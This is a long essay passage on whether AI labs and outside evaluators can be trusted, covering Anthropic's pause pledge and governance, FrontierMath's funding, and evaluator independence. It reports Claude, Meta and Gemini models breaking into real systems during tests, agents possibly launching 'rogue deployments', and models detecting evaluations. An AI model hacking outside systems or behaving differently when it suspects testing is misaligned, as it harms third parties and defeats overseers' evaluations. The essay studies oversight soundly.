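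In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), former employee Shaya Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing progress as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and left in the summer of 2026, so he probably knows the earliest stage only from colleagues. But he led an internal research infrastructure team and saw the later stages himself.

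Anthropic now competes for the lead in AI, and has argued publicly for years that it needs frontier models to study their dangers and to influence the rest of the industry. Its filing for a stock market listing went further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

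The early supporters were wrong about what Anthropic would do, but nobody can show that it broke a promise. People remember private conversations differently, and "the frontier" could mean the best public model, the best model in any lab, or the general pace of progress. The early investors were in the best position to settle the matter, because they could have asked for a written definition of the term before investing.

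### The promise to pause

Anthropic put its next assurance in writing, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in September 2023. The policy required particular safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. If its safeguards fell behind its models, Anthropic would stop training more capable ones. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, said the pledge meant that if Anthropic could not keep its tools safe, "they would stop building them."

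Outsiders could read the policy and see which safeguards Anthropic announced with each new model. But they couldn't tell whether the company had reached or come close to the point where it was supposed to pause, because Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally from its safety policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if it stopped while others carried on, it would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. Critics replied that each lab that loosens its rules on these grounds speeds up the race and gives the others a reason to loosen theirs.

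Anthropic's reason has some merit. If several careless companies are close behind, a pause by the most careful one may only change who develops more powerful AI first. In 2023 the company also had some reason to hope that others would follow it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within a year, but no law required anyone to stop. Still, a promise to stop unilaterally matters only if rivals carry on, and Anthropic must have considered that they might when it made the promise. It either changed its mind about how much a pause would help, or found pausing harder to accept as the prospect got closer.

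Anthropic withdrew this promise, and nobody has produced evidence that the company never meant to keep it. Anthropic announced the change itself, and the press covered it at the time. That was better than quietly ignoring the promise, but people who joined, funded or defended Anthropic because of it had relied on something the company could cancel whenever it chose.

Anthropic has since made some sacrifices that no rule required. Zarkesh credits it with delaying the first stage of training for its next frontier model, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But he also notes that Anthropic reversed a decision to stop offering customers "zero data retention", under which it keeps none of their data. He counts the original decision among the safety policies that Anthropic gave up because of competition.

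The delay suggests that Anthropic's leaders are more willing to slow down than the loss of the pledge implies. But they chose the delay and can end it whenever they like. According to Mowshowitz, the listing documents indicate that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators on its own but will otherwise "pace the frontier" only if the whole industry does.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also tried to protect the company's good intentions from its need for money. In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that carry this power but no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors,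 then two, and finally three.

The first trustees came largely from the movement and its surroundings. They included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had left OpenAI, and Zach Robinson, who then ran the American arm of Effective Ventures. The current four have more varied backgrounds. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, they are:

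- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on national security and joined in October

The Trust's fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed to go public. Trustees choose their own successors, who serve renewable one-year terms. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The newer trustees have fewer friends at the lab, which should help them judge it independently, but they may find it harder to tell whether a safety argument is sound.

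Since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic therefore delivered the majority it had promised. The listing in November changed who elects the other three:

| Who elects directors | Plan in 2023 | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust | 1 of 5, rising to 3 of 5 | 4 of 7, with one seat vacant | 4 of 7 |
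| Ordinary shareholders | The rest, shared with other investors | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7, decided by the founders' special share |
| Preferred shareholders (outside investors) | The rest, shared with ordinary shareholders | 1 of 7 | None separately |

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the Trust, resigned in May and that the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months the Trust had a majority of the seats on paper, but Amodei could carry a vote with the support of the two other directors elected by shareholders.

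The Trust could also lose its powers. Its designers let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe to protect investors. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) in June called Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's, but pointed to the investors' power to terminate the Trust. Outsiders did not know how large the majority had to be. In October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that allowed other shareholders to override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might have limited the Trust's choice of directors, was not public either.

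The listing revealed much more of the structure, because companies must describe such arrangements to investors and can be sued for misleading them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a single share that carries no claim on profits. Public investors split the rest. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. It disappears once fewer than three of them have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days. Employees receive another special class of shares, which can vote on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

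This is a serious weakness, but it does not make the Trust useless. OpenAI's directors had full legal power over Sam Altman in 2023 but lost within five days because the staff and the main investor sided with him. The Trust would face the same problem if it needed to act against Anthropic's founders, whatever the charter allowed. If the founders and employees had to vote publicly to overrule it, everyone would at least know about the disagreement.

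Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Anthropic can show that the Trust exists and elects directors, but outsiders have not yet seen it tested. Nobody has reported a case in which the trustees chose a director the founders opposed or refused something the founders wanted.

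### What Anthropic reports about itself

Most of what outsiders know about the behaviour of Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic. The best test of such reporting is whether the company publishes bad news, and in 2026 it did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake gave them internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

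Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, rather than blaming the set-up alone, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. These do not include another incident, which British government testers had reported separately.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) describe incidents similar to Anthropic's at two of its competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, treats such incidents as a sign that leading labs have failed to police themselves or to design safe experiments.

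Companies rarely invent embarrassing facts, so the admissions are credible. Parts of them can also be checked independently, since the owners of the affected systems have their own logs and anyone could have downloaded the package. The finding that the models hid nothing is harder to check. An outsider would need the full test records and the number of other tests Anthropic had searched for similar behaviour. The case that the British testers reported shows why outside scrutiny helps.

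Anthropic's broader assessments have the same limitation. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has questioned the methods Anthropic used to assess the dangers of its own models in its risk report. METR could do this only because Anthropic published enough for it to criticise.

Some former staff want more than voluntary reports. Joe Benton managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, which worked on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. In September 2026 he called for greater transparency and independent safeguards at AI labs, according to The New Indian Express's *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026).

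### The statement of November 2026

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the listing went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by November 24.

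The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving all have long records in AI safety. Émile Torres, a persistent critic of effective altruism, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Several signatories had won Nobel Prizes, Fields Medals or the Turing Award. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they are united by alarm at a company that has come to see its own dominance as "the greater good."

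This breadth makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but it doesn't mean that a thousand people each checked Anthropic independently. Most signatories, however distinguished, had only the public record to go on and no access to Anthropic's test results. Verdon presumably doesn't think Anthropic is building AI too quickly, so he must have signed for different reasons from Soares.

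The statement's website names about ninety signatories, and none is listed as working for METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Coefficient Giving. Staff at these organisations may disagree with the statement, or may want to appear neutral about a company they evaluate or fund work on. Some may not want to lose access to Anthropic or offend friends there. Outsiders cannot tell which reason matters most, so the staff's silence is no evidence that they approve of the company.

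*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges that the Center for AI Safety made. The evidence for them varies.

The public record supports the charge that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while selling it to investors. Mowshowitz independently read the filing the same way, and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. However, Fortune quotes a warning in the filing about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so Anthropic did not hide the danger from investors.

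**Weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy.** Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, but it announced that change, so "quietly" is inaccurate. The signatories may have had other changes in mind.

**Lobbying to weaken safety legislation.** This is the most disputed charge. In October somebody leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Mowshowitz thought it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see them. He said it left out some things that Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because they were too new. The reply did not persuade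 Mowshowitz, who thinks a company should ask for more than that in its opening draft (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The text can show whether the bill was weak, but not whether Anthropic's motive was self-serving, because a weak draft could also come from a company trying to write something Congress would pass.

Soares published a criticism the day after the statement, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the name So8res. He argues that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, because they expect to do it more safely than their competitors, takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that make building it seem necessary. He thinks Anthropic's leaders have not done so, and that they avoid plain statements about the danger. He does not claim to know whether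 building the technology for that reason is moral.

Soares gives a televised example that anyone can check. In September, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and called for a pause, and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. He had criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly."

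Soares's strongest charge, that Anthropic does too little to change the circumstances, is harder to settle because there is no agreed standard for how much a company must do. Amodei has publicly called for the industry to slow down together, and an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, but Soares wants much more.

### The case for a cautious lab at the frontier

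Anthropic's defenders argue that somebody will build these systems anyway, and that it is better if the leaders include people who take the dangers seriously. A simple model shows what has to be true for the argument to work. Suppose a cautious lab has a chance s of building the most dangerous systems first, and that the risk of catastrophe is c if it does. Without the cautious lab, a rival would get there with a risk of r. With it, the rivals' risk becomes r′, which may be higher because competition makes them hurry, or lower because they copy the cautious lab's safeguards. The cautious lab makes the world safer if:

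s × c + (1 − s) × r′ < r

In an invented example, the cautious lab has a one in three chance of being first and a 10% risk, while its rivals would have a 20% risk without it. The lab's presence lowers the overall risk as long as it does not push the rivals' risk above 25%. If its staff are too optimistic about themselves and its own risk is really 15%, that limit falls to 22.5%, so the lab can add only 2.5 percentage points to its rivals' risk instead of 5 before it does more harm than good.

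Much of the dispute is about r′. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has raised it considerably by pushing the frontier, making it easier for Chinese labs to train models on Claude's outputs, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. By contrast, CA23 (2026) grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, that commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that its models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. CA23 still opposes the strategy, which it interprets as building the most capable AI Anthropic can still control and then using its lead for safety research, because that lead is likely to be less than a month. Mowshowitz takes a position between the two, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment."

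Others suspect that AI companies talk about danger to sell their products, distract attention from present harms, or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that all of these stories are false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and many people who have left the labs are as worried as those who stayed.

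Alexander also shows that Amodei's warnings predate his company. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

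This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, since he could not have been promoting a company that did not exist. But it answers people who think the danger is invented, and the statement treats the danger as real. The statement accuses Anthropic of taking commercial advantage of a danger it is helping to create, which a sincere person could do. Soares's question is also more pointed because Amodei described in 2017 the kind of race that his company has since joined.

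### Evidence or acquaintance?

People who worked with Anthropic's founders had good evidence about their character. They saw the founders argue about safety for years, often with some harm to their careers, and even the company's critics mostly accept that the founders are sincere. Zarkesh still believes that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff, unlike OpenAI's, understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

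Friendship with the founders was much less useful for predicting what Anthropic would do once caution could cost it money. No one could observe its behavior under that pressure in 2021, because it had no revenue to lose. A supporter who knew the founders well could be right about their values and still wrong about whether the company would push the frontier of AI and whether it would pause development. Investors who trusted William Crotts at the Baptist Foundation had a similar problem, since they would not have found personal greed if they had looked for it. But Crotts committed fraud, while Anthropic's leaders changed their policies in public.

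Zarkesh describes how trust in Anthropic sustained itself inside the company. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. The argument depends on the rivals being worse, which gives staff a reason to think badly of them. Surrounded by intelligent colleagues who shared his assumptions, he did not notice how much this had shaped his own reasoning until he had left and talked to people at other labs. This is one person's account, and people who resign probably view a company more negatively than those who stay. But employees with large shareholdings also have a financial interest in viewing it favorably.

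Some criticism of Anthropic may also have gone unheard. Until 2024 some of its severance agreements, like OpenAI's exit agreements, banned former staff from criticising the company. After the outcry over OpenAI, an Anthropic co-founder said some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal the ban, and that the company would not enforce it against anyone raising safety concerns. Some former employees dispute that account and say the secrecy clause was explicit, which could be checked against the texts of the agreements.

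The labs now face the same problem with one another. If they agree to slow down together, each will have to believe that the others are complying. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the figures that labs guard most closely. OpenAI did this with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He admits that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its own position, and that the figure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. But competitors can use the published figure whatever they think of Sam Altman.

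## FrontierMath and who pays for outside checks

A lab's claims are easier to believe when someone else wrote the test, as seemed to be the case with FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024 as a collection of original mathematics problems that would take specialists hours or days to solve. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the test and that no leading AI model had solved more than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved over 25%.

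On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The line did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, owned the problems and had most of the answers.

### What the mathematicians did not know

In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors described the arrangement in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them into online editors, to keep them confidential. The contractor believed most people had assumed that Epoch would keep the questions and answers to itself. Some of the paper's named authors apparently did not know who was paying.

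Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. His reply and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* give the main terms:

| Question | Answer in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who owned the problems? | OpenAI owned the 300 it had commissioned |
| Who had them? | OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing |
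| Could Epoch show them to other labs? | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Could Epoch publish test results for any model? | Yes |
| Could Epoch name its funder in public? | Only with OpenAI's permission |
| Could Epoch tell contributors that an AI company was paying? | Yes, but it told only some of them |
| Could OpenAI train its models on the problems? | OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally |

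Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch later said it could have told contributors that an AI company was involved. Both statements can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI, but then Epoch cannot blame the contract for leaving most of the mathematicians uninformed. Some of them would probably have refused to work for an AI company.

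Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the November announcement, but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch could have postponed the announcement until then, but it published without naming OpenAI. The news site Ars Technica reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Besiroglu later wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a "non-negotiable part of our agreement".

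### A promise that covered only training

Readers on LessWrong urged Epoch to get a written version of OpenAI's promise about training. One of the contributing mathematicians was not sure this would help, because it was hard to see how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it.

Others objected that a lab can benefit from a test without training on it. If OpenAI could run the benchmark whenever it liked, it could use the scores to decide which experimental models to develop further. Some contributors had probably hoped to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities, and would instead have helped a lab develop those capabilities faster.

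Repeated testing can also inflate a score. Suppose a lab tests 20 versions of a model on the same 250 problems, and each version can really solve 20% of problems like these. Luck typically moves a score by about 2.5 percentage points, which is the standard error, √(0.2 × 0.8 / 250). The best of 20 independent results is usually about 1.9 standard errors above the average, so the lab's best version would score nearly 25%. The lab could announce that score without having trained on any of the problems, but the same version would score about 20% on new ones.

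There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Nat McAleese, who worked there, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Meyer (2025) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful".

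The economist Paul Romer thought Glazer was naive about incentives. A scientist who lies risks his career, but Romer argues in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a technology company may only need people to believe a lie until it has an unbeatable lead. In terms of the Pokémon card model, the damage to its reputation comes too late to matter. Romer also pointed out that OpenAI would have the statements of the 50 held-out problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He was sure OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

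He was wrong about that. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch published its own result on April 18, 2025, and that o3 scored about 10%. The gap does not prove that OpenAI lied. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the 25%, he said that it came from "aggressive" computing settings, and BusinessGhana explains that the public model had less computing power behind it. Even so, customers who tried o3 that spring did not get the version that scored 25%.

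### Testing for an advantage

Epoch AI has since published exactly what OpenAI can see. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) also compares one OpenAI model's results on the problems OpenAI can see and the ones it can't. Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, and Tier 4 is a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
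| Problems OpenAI can see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI can see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| Its score where OpenAI does not | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had helped the model much, the model should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did better on them in Tiers 1–3 but worse in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring. But the held-out part of Tiers 1–3 has only 53 problems, so luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points, and the test would probably miss a real advantage smaller than that. Romer's objection also still applies to Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI has all 290 problem statements. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are better evidence, since OpenAI has neither their statements nor their solutions.

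A more basic fault, which outsiders could not easily see, was that many of the benchmark's problems contained errors. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Together these made up 42% of the problems, about eight times the first estimate. Secrecy kept the answers from most AI developers, but it also meant that few mathematicians could find the mistakes.

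The faulty problems might still help detect leaks, because a model that had memorised the official answers would repeat their errors, while one that solved the problems itself would rarely arrive at the same wrong answers.

Epoch has changed its practices since 2025. It promised to tell contributors about industry money and data access before they start work, and its benchmark pages now mention OpenAI's funding and access. Schmidt Sciences, a charity, paid for a later benchmark of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on that benchmark, anyone can buy the programs that check solutions, on the same terms as everyone else. OpenAI has also paid for work on these programs, but nobody can buy the answers because no one knows them.

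*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, goes further. Its 68 problems were all unsolved in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%). Readers don't need to trust the funder, and need to trust Epoch only to describe honestly how it ran the test. Most questions about AI safety can't be settled by a proof like this.

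### Who pays the evaluators

To judge how a model behaves, or how well a lab controls it, outside evaluators need things that only the lab has. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, three of the best known, get their money in different ways.

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning that labs let it run their models without charge. These tokens are worth a lot. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 of computing per problem, so testing one model on their 68 problems could cost up to $20,400.

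Apollo Research thinks evaluators should earn a fair market price for their work, as they do in older industries, and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay one. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo to refusing payment that depends on the result, taking no other grants or investments from labs it evaluates, and keeping staff with a financial interest in a lab away from evaluations of that lab. Arthur Andersen's fee did not depend on its opinion either, but an unfavourable opinion could still have lost it the client. Apollo faces the same problem. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

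Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, so it does not need the labs' money. It does need their cooperation, and the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country. The institute also helps fund METR, so when the two agree, their opinions are not entirely independent.

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, while labs supply free use of models | The organisations it works for | The British government |
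| Access | Internal models of four labs in early 2026, with their unedited reasoning | Days before some releases; a team inside OpenAI from November 2026 | Models shortly before release |
| Limits on publication | Labs can withhold their own confidential information | OpenAI can remove confidential information and must confirm what its staff reveal | The institute publishes research of its own, and labs summarise some of its tests |
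| If a lab refuses | The public may never know | Apollo can report that OpenAI would not confirm a finding | It relies on cooperation |

All three have had little time for testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates from labs' and evaluators' reports. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and Apollo had less than a week with the same model. An evaluator can run prepared tests in that time, but it can hardly investigate a strange result soon enough to influence the release.

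Tests before a release also miss what labs do with models in private. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that labs' published evaluations may not have represented the conditions in which models ran (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic were running models without the safeguards used in the public versions.

### Who can block a finding

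METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its 2025 report on GPT-5, and said so at the top. Its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve it. The labs' publicity departments would probably not have chosen its conclusion that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

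METR is unusually frank about the limits of the arrangement. The labs could redact confidential information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the labs. One reader of the report commented that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation.

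METR also let any lab withdraw silently at any time before the lab approved the use of its information. Four labs appear in the report, but outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew, refused to join or was never invited. METR may restrict information about its relationships with labs, and about its funding, even among its own staff, according to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026). The promise of silence probably persuaded some labs to take part, but it also lets labs refuse without consequence.

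METR has not lost access over its criticism so far. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May 2026 that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Updates*, Anthropic let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release and review two more sections of its next risk report. In October, METR published weaknesses that one of its staff and a Redwood researcher had found in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact there the same month.

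Outsiders may still doubt METR's independence. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that industry sceptics see its ties to Anthropic as a reason for competitors to reject it as an evaluator. One such tie is that METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR's critical reviews are a fair answer to the suspicion that it protects Anthropic, though they might not satisfy a rival lab.

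### When the model suspects a test

Even with good access and firm publication rights, outside evaluators would face a technical problem, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If that suspicion changes the model's behaviour at all, the results are weak evidence of what it would do when it thinks the situation is real, though the 96% figure does not show that the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

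Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 cases and the model suspects a test in all but 40. Suppose also that it behaves dangerously in 1% of the cases where it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. The evaluator then has about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of seeing no dangerous behaviour. If the model had never suspected a test, that chance would be less than one in 20,000. So an honest evaluator with full access could report a thousand tests with at most one failure, yet have learned nothing from most of them.

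Evaluators can read the model's reasoning to find cases where it suspected a test, which is one reason METR's access to unedited reasoning matters. This method would not work if the model hid its suspicion.

### The funders behind the evaluators

Refusing the labs' money makes an evaluator more dependent on philanthropists, and AI safety has few large ones. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, of which $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient. One grant in October 2026 was for $22.7 million.

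The page also lists Epoch's contracts, including several with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but doesn't give their amounts. Readers can therefore work out Coefficient's share of the donations but not the labs' share of Epoch's income. Epoch discloses that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that these would pay off in the futures where its work matters most, but they also give Epoch, which publishes influential measurements of AI progress, a reason to hope that investors are impressed.

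More of the money will soon come from people who own part of a lab. Olson reported in September that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public. At that price, the 5% of its shares that the company has pledged to charity would be worth $100 billion, about 240 times the $409 million that Coefficient gave in 2025. The price may fall, and most of the money may go to other causes. But 1% of that $100 billion would still be $1 billion for AI safety, not counting donations from the founders or staff.

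METR's ban on donations from lab employees will protect it from some of this money. As worded, the ban does not cover investors or former employees who kept their shares. METR already receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, helps to finance. Coefficient's policy of giving its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity addresses the financial interest more directly. Neither rule can address conflicts of interest from friendship or marriage, for which funders mostly rely on disclosure, as Open Philanthropy did with its 2017 grant to OpenAI.

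Grantees can probably criticise labs more safely than they can criticise funders. METR has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. An organisation like Epoch would have to replace almost all its donations if it lost Coefficient's support, so it has a strong reason to avoid criticising Coefficient, even if Coefficient would never punish it. People who hold back for this reason rarely say so, which makes the effect hard to measure.

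No outside body routinely vets the funders. Public tax returns and, for a listed company like Anthropic, audited accounts make it easier to check where the money comes from than it was with FTX. But tax returns don't show whether a funder favours its friends or avoids grants that might embarrass a lab. The people who ask about this are mostly journalists, forum writers and other funders, such as Manifund.

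Funders have a reasonable defence. To judge whether an evaluator is competent, a donor needs to understand AI, and many of the people who do have worked at a lab, invested in one or are friends with someone who did. Excluding all of them would leave the decisions to people who could more easily fall for a bad evaluator's marketing.

Independence is also expensive. Epoch approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it took OpenAI's money. One LessWrong reader estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, much less than the $8.5 million that Coefficient gave Epoch in April 2025. If a philanthropist had paid for the problems in 2024, Epoch could have kept them from every lab, and the mathematicians would have got the arrangement they thought they had.

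METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, none of it from labs. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and donors to TED's Audacious Project, but not Coefficient, the field's biggest funder. This shows that an evaluator can raise large sums without Coefficient's money. But METR does not list the amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one or two of these donors supply most of its budget.

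## What the cases share and where they differ

Four of the seven cases ended in criminal convictions. No court has found fraud in the other three, which concern a chief executive's candour, promises that companies reworded or withdrew, and a funder that a nonprofit did not name.

| Case | Who vouched | The claim | A cheap check | Who made it | What became of the warning | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
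| New Era | Templeton, Simon, charities already paid | Anonymous donors double deposits | Compare the tax return with the promises | Albert Meyer | Colleagues and agencies dismissed it until a reporter listened | Bankruptcy in 1995, prison |
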